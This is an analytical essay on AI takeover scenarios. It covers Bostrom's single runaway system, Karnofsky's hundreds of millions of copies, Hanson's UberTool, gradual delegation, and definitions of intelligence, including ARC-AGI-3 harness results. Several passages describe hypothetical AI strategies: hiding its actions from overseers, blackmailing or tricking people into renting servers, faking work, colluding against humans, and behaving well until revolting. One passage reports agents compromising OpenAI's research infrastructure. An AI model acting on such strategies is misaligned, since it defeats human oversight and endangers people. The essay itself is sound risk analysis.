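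A separate evaluation used real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

A successful attack could give a hostile AI money, secrets, computing power or control of machines connected to the network. But the AI could steal only what the victim has, and breaking into a mirror factory's computers would not give it the skills of the people who polish the mirrors.

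### Using other people's hands

An AI without a body can still pay people to do things. Amodei's imagined geniuses order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to humans, as a manager working from home does. In the saturation model, hiring people lets an AI turn money into physical means. The $2 million that one AI forecasting system reportedly made by trading would pay 20 people $100,000 each for a year. That might staff a small laboratory, but it would be far too little to build a chip factory.

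Employees don't have to know who they really work for or what their work will be used for, so an AI could hire people who would never knowingly help it. It would have more trouble with work that looks dangerous, requires a licence, or depends on a supplier who asks questions. An AI might do better to influence someone who runs a laboratory or commands soldiers, because that person already has the staff, equipment and permission.

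A three-person RAND team led by Michael Vermeer examined what an AI would need to cause human extinction. Vermeer describes the 2025 study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by looking at nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

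They concluded that firing all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. They still considered engineered diseases a plausible extinction threat, though an AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They also found that very potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but only if the AI organised their production on an enormous scale without anyone stopping it.

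According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without humans, since it would have to finish the job after society collapsed

The team thought that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. Only the third depends mainly on cognitive skill. The second and fourth depend heavily on what people have built and connected to AI. The Sociable, in its account of the study, reports that AI could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

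Takeover requires less than extinction, because an AI that wanted control could keep people alive to run the power stations and polish the mirrors. In a reply to the study, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI already in control could order some people to make weapons and use them on the rest, and could take as long as it liked. This is a fair criticism of any argument that treats a lack of robots or factories as permanent protection. But the reply assumes that humans have already lost control. Before that, the AI would have to get physical means from people who could still refuse.

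## How fast and how plausible a takeover would be

Whether an AI could take over, and how quickly, depends on the route it takes. An AI that had to build its own factories would need years, while one that people had already put in charge of factories might only need to stop following orders. Writers on the subject mostly have one of four routes in mind.

| Route | Cognition | Tools | Resources | Access | What could stop it |
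|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system far ahead of everyone | Beyond the rest of civilisation in at least some fields | Invents its own | Few at first | A way out of its developer's control | Early detection, slow experiments, lack of physical means |
| Many copies at about human level | That of a skilled professional | Ordinary ones | Enormous computing power | Servers that humans can't shut down | Cutting the power, AI systems that side with humans |
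| A group with private tools | Enough to keep improving its tools | Better than anyone else's | Money to live on while it keeps its tools secret | Its own staff and laboratories | Leaks, copying, running out of improvements |
| Gradual gains through the economy | Somewhat better or cheaper than human workers | Those of the whole economy | Grow as AI does more of the work | Whatever people hand over | People who keep the power to take it back |

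### One system far ahead of everyone

In Bostrom's scenario, the AI starts on its developer's computers without money or allies, and has to use its cognitive abilities to get them, by hacking, persuading and inventing. It would first acquire most of these skills by improving itself, so the scenario depends on self-improvement going very far before anyone interferes.

A takeover would also be easier if the skills it requires improved together. AI systems have become very good at breaking into undefended networks but have only matched the best human forecasters. An AI might get into a defence ministry's computers long before it could predict how the ministry would respond.

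In Bostrom's scenario, the AI avoids any takeover attempt that humans might detect and stop, so it would have to know how closely they were watching. Waiting would give it time to find out, but other developers could use that time to build their own systems.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems could defeat humanity without being much cleverer than people. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first system that can do any job a person could do from a computer can use the same machines to run many copies of it. Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that they could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5–10% of the world's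 working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to fit more copies on each one.

At present prices, this is still far away. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026, AI agents at OpenAI worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. The median researcher's use cost $2,400 a day at list prices. Dividing that cost by 5.7 gives roughly $420 per agent per day, although this mixes a median with an average. At that price, 300 million agents would cost about $46 trillion a year, a large part of everything the world produces. But the price of having AI do a given task has been halving about every six months. If that continues for five more years, the same workforce would cost about $45 billion a year, which a very large company could afford.

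Working-age humans would still outnumber 300 million copies by more than ten to one and would own nearly all the weapons and factories. Karnofsky expects the copies to multiply into the billions and compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can attack us only through the internet.

The AIs would also need somewhere safe to run, since people could cut the power to a few big data centres. Karnofsky suggests that they might persuade, trick or blackmail humans into renting property and servers for them, or fake their work so that a company believes its machines are making it money. A site that could run millions of copies would use a great deal of electricity, but power companies don't normally check what their customers' computers are running.

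Karnofsky argues that spreading AI across many companies and governments wouldn't prevent a takeover if the AI systems share goals that humans don't and are willing to work together. This answers the usual objection that no single system could overpower the rest. If AI systems had 60% of the world's total strength and humans had 40%, the AI systems would be the stronger side if they all revolted. If a third of them stayed loyal to humans, the rebels would have only 40%. The outcome then depends on whether systems from different developers would cooperate against people, and greater intelligence doesn't determine whether they would.

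Karnofsky also expects warning signs, but thinks they might not prevent a takeover, since people in a revolution can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly. In his scenario, AI systems cause scattered trouble, and the world goes on using them. Something similar has happened on a small scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company discovered in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions, and paused some training for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra models further, and the computing power they received for one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Researchers gave most of the freed computing power to other models, so the total hardly changed.

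### A company that keeps its best tools

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson asked readers of the blog Overcoming Bias to imagine a company, UberTool, that finds a set of tools that are good for improving each other. Most companies sell the better tools they make, but UberTool keeps its main improvements secret and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. Once its costs are low enough, it suddenly expands and takes over most of the world's industries.

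Hanson asked what could convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped people improve other tools, but such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three bursts in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

His test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer whose laboratory developed the mouse and early forms of hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart planned for his team to use its tools to build better ones. The tools were excellent, and the world eventually adopted them, but they never put his team far ahead of everyone else.

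Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. A mouse saves a programmer some time but doesn't improve the programmer's brain, which does most of the programming. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving the system that makes the improvements. He and Hanson also disagreed about where rapid growth would happen. Hanson expected it to spread across many firms, because firms buy from and copy each other, while Yudkowsky thought one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

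Today's AI companies are partway between Engelbart's laboratory and UberTool. They sell access to their models, but they keep many of their training methods secret and can use a new model before customers do. The tools they are improving also help generate ideas for the next version. According to The Rundown AI, researchers at OpenAI told interviewers that humans came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

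### A thousandfold handicap

A simple model shows what UberTool would need. Suppose a challenger starts with a thousandth of its rivals' resources and equally good tools, and each side's strength is its resources multiplied by the quality of its tools. The challenger's tools then double in quality every month, while its rivals' own tools double every year.

If the challenger keeps its tools private, it gains 11/12 of a doubling on its rivals each month. It needs about ten doublings to make up a factor of 1,000, so it catches up after about 11 months. But if its rivals copy each tool three months after it appears, the challenger's tools are never more than three doublings ahead, or eight times as good, and its strength never exceeds 0.8% of theirs.

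| Months | Challenger's strength compared with its rivals', no copying | With copying after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 30% | 0.8% |
| 11 | 108% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 205% | 0.8% |

Without copying, the challenger still looks harmless after six months but is twice as strong as everyone else after a year. Rivals who judged it by its strength at six months would have very little time to change their minds.

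If the challenger's tools double every *T* months and its rivals take *D* months to copy them, its greatest possible lead in tools is

2^(*D*/*T*)

To make up a factor of 1,000, the copying delay must last about ten doubling times. With monthly doublings, the challenger must keep each tool secret for ten months. With a three-month delay, its tools must double about every nine days. Making the delay twice as long increases the lead as much as making the tools improve twice as fast, so preventing leaks can help the challenger as much as better engineering.

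A challenger with fewer rivals to catch needs a much shorter copying delay. If it started with an eighth of its rivals' strength, a delay of only three months would let it catch up. A leading AI company backed by a government would be in a far better position than a single rogue program with a stolen bank account.

The model assumes that better tools can multiply strength without limit, which favors the challenger. Under Kording and Marinescu's saturation formula, even infinitely good tools for thinking would only double the challenger's strength, to 0.2% of its rivals'. To catch up, the challenger would need tools that also got it more machines, workers or territory.

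### A gradual explosion

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a group could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress were fairly gradual, by which he meant something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He reasoned that at any time since that revolution began, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could probably have conquered the world. For example, a fleet of wooden sailing ships would quickly lose to ironclads. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years should give the same advantage, and leads of that length are fairly common.

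He later found a mistake in this, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo 2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. A lead measured in months shrinks as everybody speeds up. If the world makes 100 discoveries a year and one company has 300 secret ones, the company is three years ahead. If progress then becomes ten times as fast, the world makes 1,000 discoveries a year, and the same 300 secrets amount to a lead of under four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need 3,000 secrets, as many as it would have needed for a 30-year lead at the old speed.

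If most progress is public, speeding it up doesn't bring a leader closer to dominance. Similarly, in the thousandfold model, if 90% of the challenger's monthly doubling came from public discoveries that its rivals could also use, it would double relative to them only every ten months, and catching up would take more than eight years.

But rivals need time to steal or rediscover whatever a company does keep secret, and this delay may not shrink as fast as progress accelerates. If tools double every year and rivals need a year to copy them, the leader's tools are at most twice as good. If they double ten times as fast and copying still takes a year, the leader's can be about 1,000 times as good. Kokotajlo had something like this in mind when he told a commenter that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past. He was unsure whether slow leaks would outweigh his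 correction. He also guessed that it would probably be enough for one corporation to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years.

Analysts disagree about how easily rivals could copy or counter a lead in AI. Rendall and colleagues cite some who think espionage could quickly wipe out any country's lead, and the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some military countermeasures. Other analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, leaving the enemy unable to strike back. Rendall and colleagues point out that such fears, even if unfounded, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. A challenger that its rivals discover at month six, when it has 4.5% of their strength, might therefore not survive until month 11.

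Kokotajlo imagines AI systems taking over a company, which then takes over the American government from inside rather than fighting the United States. The company would use AI-assisted lobbying, activism and perhaps some underhanded dealing. Like Cortés with his local allies, it would use other people's strength, so it wouldn't need to match resources a thousand times its own.

### How fast AI is improving its own tools

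A doubling every month is an assumption. Evidence about the real speed comes mostly from AI companies, whose researchers now use AI agents for much of their work.

According to The Rundown AI's summary of figures that OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, agents completed a growing share of delegated research tasks without human help. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the improvement may have come from people learning which tasks to delegate.

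AI agents do much better at some kinds of work than others, which the averages don't show. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). An agent with a 46% chance of completing each task would finish a four-task project without help about 4% of the time.

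OpenAI reported in September that humans had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that AI agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output, and the company expected computing power to become a more important bottleneck as others disappeared. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

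AI can speed up research considerably before it can do research alone. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, describes a pilot that tried to measure how much a better model helps its users. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster, each using one of two models assigned at random. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, did as well in about 4.4 hours as those using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. A laboratory with sole access to the newer model would have a speed advantage of about that size on this task.

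Researchers' opinions suggest a similar gain. The median respondent in an OpenAI survey said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If output is proportional to headcount, this implies they believe six people with agents can do at least as much work as ten without them, a gain of about 1.7 times per person.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup, but the estimate didn't come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

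Suppose the rivals' tools still double once a year and the challenger's double 1.9 times a year. The challenger then gains 0.9 of a doubling each year, so it needs about 11 years to close a 1,000-fold gap, compared with 11 months in the original UberTool example. It would take longer still because all the leading companies have AI agents too.

The speed-up may be growing quickly, though. Anthropic reports that its model Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August, by a measure that relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to this work are also getting harder to measure. We could therefore be late to notice if the loop became much stronger.

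### Gradual gains through the economy

AI systems could also end up in control because people keep giving them more to do, without any secret laboratory or revolt. A company might let an AI handle its purchasing, then its hiring, then its strategy, leaving competitors that keep human managers slower and more expensive. No AI would have to be much cleverer than the people it replaces, and people would supply the tools, resources and access.

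Sienicki and Sienicki divide this route into three parts: important authority passes to AI, people become less able to influence what happens, and they lose any realistic way to regain that influence. They stress that delegation alone doesn't lead to permanent disempowerment. People may keep the final say, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. An airline that uses an autopilot can still train pilots, but training them would be much harder after 30 years without any.

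AI systems could gain power gradually and then take over suddenly. Kokotajlo describes powerful AI systems deciding that it is time to abandon their human employers and form their own coalition, much as revolutionaries would. Karnofsky imagines AI systems behaving well for years while people connect them to robots, vehicles and weapons, so that they already have most of what they need when they revolt. The takeover itself might last only a week after decades of preparation, most of it done by people.

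An AI that works for a company doesn't own what it earns, and humans with good AI tools might keep many of the jobs, as Grace suggests. Both would slow a takeover but may not stop it, since whoever manages the money day to day has some control over it even without owning it.

### The case for speed

One of the main disputes between the AI Futures Project and "AI as Normal Technology" is how quickly people will hand decisions over to AI. In the latter, Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, at least for decisions with serious consequences. They point to fields like criminal justice and medicine, where most prediction tools still use simple, old statistical methods, partly for safety reasons. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

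The AI Futures Project replies that official hospital software is the wrong measure of how fast AI is adopted. A survey found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly on their own initiative. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. The AI Futures Project thinks the pace depends on the keenest adopters, and it is mainly concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are already skilled at using AI and face little regulation of how they use it.

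This argument is convincing about how fast people will start asking AI for advice, but not about how fast they will give it access to important systems. A doctor who types a question into ChatGPT hasn't given it control of the hospital's drug supply. AI companies are the important case for a fast takeover, because an intelligence explosion could happen inside them whatever hospitals did.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that there is a limit to how fast AI can learn from the real world. A chess program can teach itself in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because nobody could safely let them practise on busy roads until they were already quite good. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and attributes the delay to AI systems needing far more data than people do, a need that could shrink. This is a good reply, although a teenager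 has already spent 16 years learning how objects and other people move.

The two sides differ less on self-improvement than their reputations suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to increase gradually, without a sudden moment when it begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have no sudden jumps either. The project compares exponential growth to Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the one next to it, but the slope is extremely steep.

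The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to help with the bottlenecks outside AI companies, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This assumes that a large cognitive advantage brings a large advantage in persuasion, but the evidence so far supports this only for modest requests.

### When every step is harder than the last

The political scientist Hanania, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, doubts that greater intelligence would get an AI very far. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, and the paperclip maximiser is Bostrom's imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.) He suspects that extra intelligence wouldn't help much with most problems, because they are either too easy, such as five times five, or too hard. Someone with an IQ of 120 would give better advice on bringing democracy to China than someone with an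 IQ of 80, but Hanania isn't sure that someone with an IQ of 160 would do better still. He thinks we overestimate intelligence because we focus on the few things that only clever people can do.

Like Reed, Hanania doubts that simulating the world would help an AI much. Even a party gets complicated quickly, since three guests form three pairs and six form 15. The AI would also have to test its model against reality, which it doesn't yet control.

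An AI could instead take over step by step, starting with its company, then a government, then the world. But each step would be harder than the last, and a slower takeover would give people more time to respond and build other AI systems to stop it. Hanania concludes that a truly intelligent AI would foresee this and settle for making its company more efficient. He calls himself a complete novice on AI and says his confidence is low.

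Each step toward a takeover is harder than the last, but an AI also gets stronger with each success. An AI that had taken over a large company, for example, could use the company's money and staff in its next attempt. If its strength grew as fast as its opponents', it might have the same chance of success at every step. With an 80% chance at each of five steps, it would complete all five about a third of the time, which is far too high a risk. Hanania's argument is stronger if failure at any step would expose the AI and so prevent it from trying again.

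A reader replied that nobody can know what an AI with an IQ of 1,000 would think of, and that it might engineer a deadly disease. We can't rule this out, but the same reply could be made to any argument that a task is too hard. The conclusion that a clever AI would choose to behave is not very reassuring, because the AI would behave only while its chances of taking over were poor, and those chances would change as people gave AI systems more to control.

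### An AI's own control problem

Gans argues that an AI might not seek power even if power would be useful to it. Suppose a paperclip AI can become more powerful only by building another AI that specialises in gaining power. This specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and want different things, so it would keep everything it seized, and no paperclips would be made. The paperclip AI therefore has the same reason to worry about building the specialist as humans have to worry about building an AI they can't control, and in the model it always decides not to build the specialist.

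The AI would still build research specialists, because they are too weak to take its resources. It could therefore keep getting better at making paperclips, but it would have to trade for its wire, and humans would be no worse off.

Gans discusses two ways the AI could get around this problem. It could program the specialist to seize resources and hand them over, but he doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be quite sure it had finished and would keep gathering power just in case. The more serious possibility is that an AI could improve itself while keeping its original goals, and so would not need a specialist. The danger would then return, and Gans says he can't settle in the paper whether such an AI is possible.

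The result also depends on the AI being certain that the specialist would betray it. Suppose it can safely make 100 paperclips, or build a specialist with a 1% chance of staying loyal and bringing in enough wire for a million. The gamble is worth 10,000 paperclips on average, so the AI should take it. It might also gamble if it expected humans or a rival AI to replace it soon. People also understand the control problem, and that has not stopped them from building more capable AI.

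Identical copies also avoid the problem, because an AI that wants more paperclips can probably trust a copy of itself to want the same. Gans's argument therefore applies less well to Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of ordinary workers than to an AI that has to redesign itself to become far more capable.

### Speed and likelihood

Some of these considerations mainly affect how long a takeover would take. Slow experiments, the time it takes to build factories and cautious hospital managers would all delay an AI, but a patient one could wait. Others affect whether a takeover would happen even with plenty of time. They include whether AI systems want power, whether they would cooperate with each other against humans, and whether people can still do without AI systems.

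Fast copying makes it hard for any one company or system to dominate the rest, whether that is UberTool or a single AI that races ahead. But it also spreads powerful AI systems more quickly, which could help them if they later acted together. Humans could therefore lose control to AI systems as a group even if no single company or system gains a decisive strategic advantage.

Delay reduces the chance of a takeover only if people use the time. Suppose it takes 18 months to notice a threat and build a defence, and that each defence has an independent 30% chance of working. A six-month takeover would be over before the first defence was ready, while a ten-year takeover would leave time for six attempts, with an 88% chance that at least one works. But people may never start building defences during a gradual handover that seems to be making everyone richer.

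Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap, which may grow or shrink, between what AI systems can do and what people can control. The gap can grow without danger while the safeguards still have a comfortable margin, but it may already be too wide even if it isn't growing. Slower progress gives people more time to strengthen the safeguards but doesn't by itself make an unsafe arrangement safe.

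## What "intelligence" means and why the answer depends on it

Hanania's reader worried about what an AI with an IQ of 1,000 might think of. IQ tests rank people against each other, with 15 points to a standard deviation, so a score of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average. Far too few people have ever lived for anyone to rank that high. The reader presumably meant "incredibly clever", which could mean that the AI reasons very well, learns very fast, or nearly always gets what it wants. Only an AI of the last kind is sure to get its way in a conflict with humans.

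### Four definitions

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence by results, as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also gave a formula for an agent's score:

score = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. *V* is the agent's expected success in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simpler environments get more weight. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another gets about a thousandth of the weight.

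Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also object that no system with limited resources could do well in so many environments. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method is best for every problem. But that theorem applies when all problems count equally, and in Legg and Hutter's formula they don't. An agent could also score higher than a human without doing well in every environment.

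François Chollet proposed a different definition in 2019. A developer can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data, so Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His definition takes into account what the system already knew, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks were from familiar ones. Suppose two beginners reach the same standard at poker, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000. The first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense, even if the second keeps practising and ends up the better player.

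Bostrom doesn't define intelligence, but he defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, criticizes the lack of a measurable definition of intelligence and argues that an intelligence explosion would require superiority only in the domains that help a system improve itself. A machine could redesign its own software without being good at poetry, for example. Winning a conflict would require a different set of skills, which might also be small.

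Narayanan and Kapoor would rather drop the word "intelligence". They think comparisons of intelligence between species have no clear meaning, and that power is what matters. In their account, growing capabilities could give AI systems more power, which could lead to a loss of human control. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They also point out that modern humans are in a sense superintelligent compared with people who had no technology.

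### The takeover argument under each definition

The takeover argument holds that greater intelligence leads to greater power, and then to a takeover too quick for humans to stop. The table shows what each definition of intelligence settles in advance. One definition is reasoning ability, which is close to what most people mean by intelligence and to what "cognitive advantage" measures.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | What is true by definition | What needs evidence |
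|---|---|---|
| Success at goals in many environments | A far more intelligent system usually gets what it wants, including power if that helps | That anyone can build such a system, and that its success extends to conflicts with humans |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills | The system needs less practice than people do | That it can get the practice, and that the skills it learns are enough to win |
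| Superiority in nearly all domains of interest | The system beats people at strategy, hacking and persuasion, if those count as domains of interest | That one system will be so good at everything, and that this outweighs humans' numbers and equipment |
| Reasoning ability | The system draws better conclusions from the same information | That better reasoning wins conflicts |
| No single quality, only capability and power | A system with enough power could override humans | That capable systems will get so much power, and will use it against people |

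None of the definitions shows that a takeover would be fast.

If intelligence means success at achieving goals, it brings power more or less automatically, but a very intelligent system is much harder to build. A program that can't get data, factories or permission will fail at many of its goals, so it isn't very intelligent in this sense, however well it reasons. Even a high score under Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't quite guarantee a successful takeover, because the score is a sum over a vast number of environments. An agent could do very well in nearly all of them and still fail in the one where it starts in a guarded data centre and has to overpower humanity.

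If intelligence means reasoning ability, people may be able to build a very intelligent system soon. AI systems already prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But anyone who argues that such a system could take over still has to show that better reasoning would defeat an opponent with more people, money and weapons.

People can easily switch between defining intelligence as reasoning ability and defining it as success partway through an argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people will build AI systems that reason far better than any human, and a 30% chance that such systems, if built, could overpower humanity. The chance of both is 27%. Someone who defines intelligence as success would describe the same 27% risk as a 27% chance of building a far more intelligent system, which would certainly be able to overpower humanity. Combining the 90% from the first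 description with the certainty from the second gives a risk of 90%, more than three times too high.

Sceptics can also get a lot out of a definition. Benthall starts from Bostrom's equation for how fast intelligence *I* grows:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

*O* is the effort that goes into improving the system, and *R*, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve. If the system applies all its intelligence to the task, then *O* = *I*. Intelligence that starts at 1 will then reach about 22,000 by time 10 if *R* stays at 1, but only 11 if *R* rises in step with *I*.

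Benthall then treats prediction as an essential part of intelligence and argues that *R* must rise. Once a system's calculations are perfectly accurate, they can't improve further, and they can't run faster than its hardware allows. It can get better data only by interacting with the world. These limits are real, but we can't tell from them how far above human performance they lie, and an AI with an internet connection and millions of users gets new data all day. The argument works much better against an AI that tries to become superintelligent by reasoning on a computer cut off from the outside world.

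### Where an agent ends and its tools begin

All these definitions assume that we know which parts of the world belong to the agent. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art and remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. It qualifies because he always has it with him, can easily find things in it and trusts what is written in it. A book that he would have to fetch from a library wouldn't normally qualify.

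Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, similarly argues that a language model with a calculator, a web browser and a code interpreter is a different cognitive system from the same model alone. Krakauer compares testing the model without those tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down, and concludes that intelligence belongs to the individual and the tools together.

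This is reasonable, but it makes the size of an AI's advantage depend on what we count as part of the AI. Suppose an AI has a skill of 4, a human has a skill of 2, and a tool adds 8 to the skill of whoever uses it. Without the tool, the AI is twice as skilled as the human. If we count the tool as part of the AI and forget that humans could have it too, the scores are 12 and 2, and the AI is six times as skilled. If both have the tool, the scores are 12 and 10, and the AI is only 1.2 times as skilled. People who disagree about whether AI is "six times as intelligent" or "1.2 times" may therefore disagree only about who has the tool.

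In a conflict, it matters more whether an opponent can take the tool away. A pickpocket could steal Otto's notebook but not Inga's memory. Similarly, an AI that rents computing power from a company could lose that power overnight, and people who rely on an AI assistant could lose the assistant just as quickly.

### One model, two scores

The boundary problem has already caused an argument about ARC-AGI-3, one of the best-known tests of AI. The test is a set of simple, turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. The organisation behind the test, which Chollet co-founded, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

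A language model needs a *harness* to play the games, which is software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse previous work.

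| Model | Standard harness | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | About 13% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's own test, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the change, and The Decoder reports the higher score, which put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol had been well behind with the standard harness.

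TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026) stresses in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with the adapter. The 70.3% figure is from ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the 99.9% score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the software around the model. But GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help and scored only 38.3%, so the model matters too. Preserved reasoning added about 25 percentage points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score and 37 to GPT-6 Astra's. The stronger model gained more points, but the weaker model's score tripled while the stronger one's rose by only about 60%.

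With the standard harness, a model has to rely on its own notes, roughly as Otto does, while the adapter gives it something more like Inga's memory. In these games, relying on notes is clearly worse and also more expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the adapter, presumably because without the adapter the model has to work things out again.

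Chollet accepts settings that nobody developed specially for the test and that every customer can use. According to The Decoder, he said that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but he accepts this as long as the settings and the cost are clear to everyone. On that view both scores are valid, the lower as a measure of what the model can do with its own notes and the higher as a measure of what it can do with the memory that customers can give it.

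The higher score is probably the better guide to what a hostile AI could do. An AI that escaped with a copy of itself would need software to preserve its reasoning, but that software is far easier to get than a chip factory. If humans managed to take the software away, the AI would still score 70.3%.

It is harder to say what either score shows about intelligence in Chollet's sense. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the game levels, so it learns these games very efficiently. But Chollet's definition also counts the experience a system brings to the task. These models have trained on enormous amounts of text, though human players also bring a lifetime of experience. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but not proof of general intelligence, and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

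A high score also doesn't show that a system would be dangerous. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a program that anyone can download and run offline. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same with the standard harness, but the result gives us no reason to think that Tufa Labs' program could break into a well-defended computer network.

### Against a single scale

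*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that we can't rank all minds from less to more intelligent. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, much as Legg and Hutter do. But there are many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to decide how much each should count. For any formula that gives an AI an overall score, an equally plausible formula would give a very different score.

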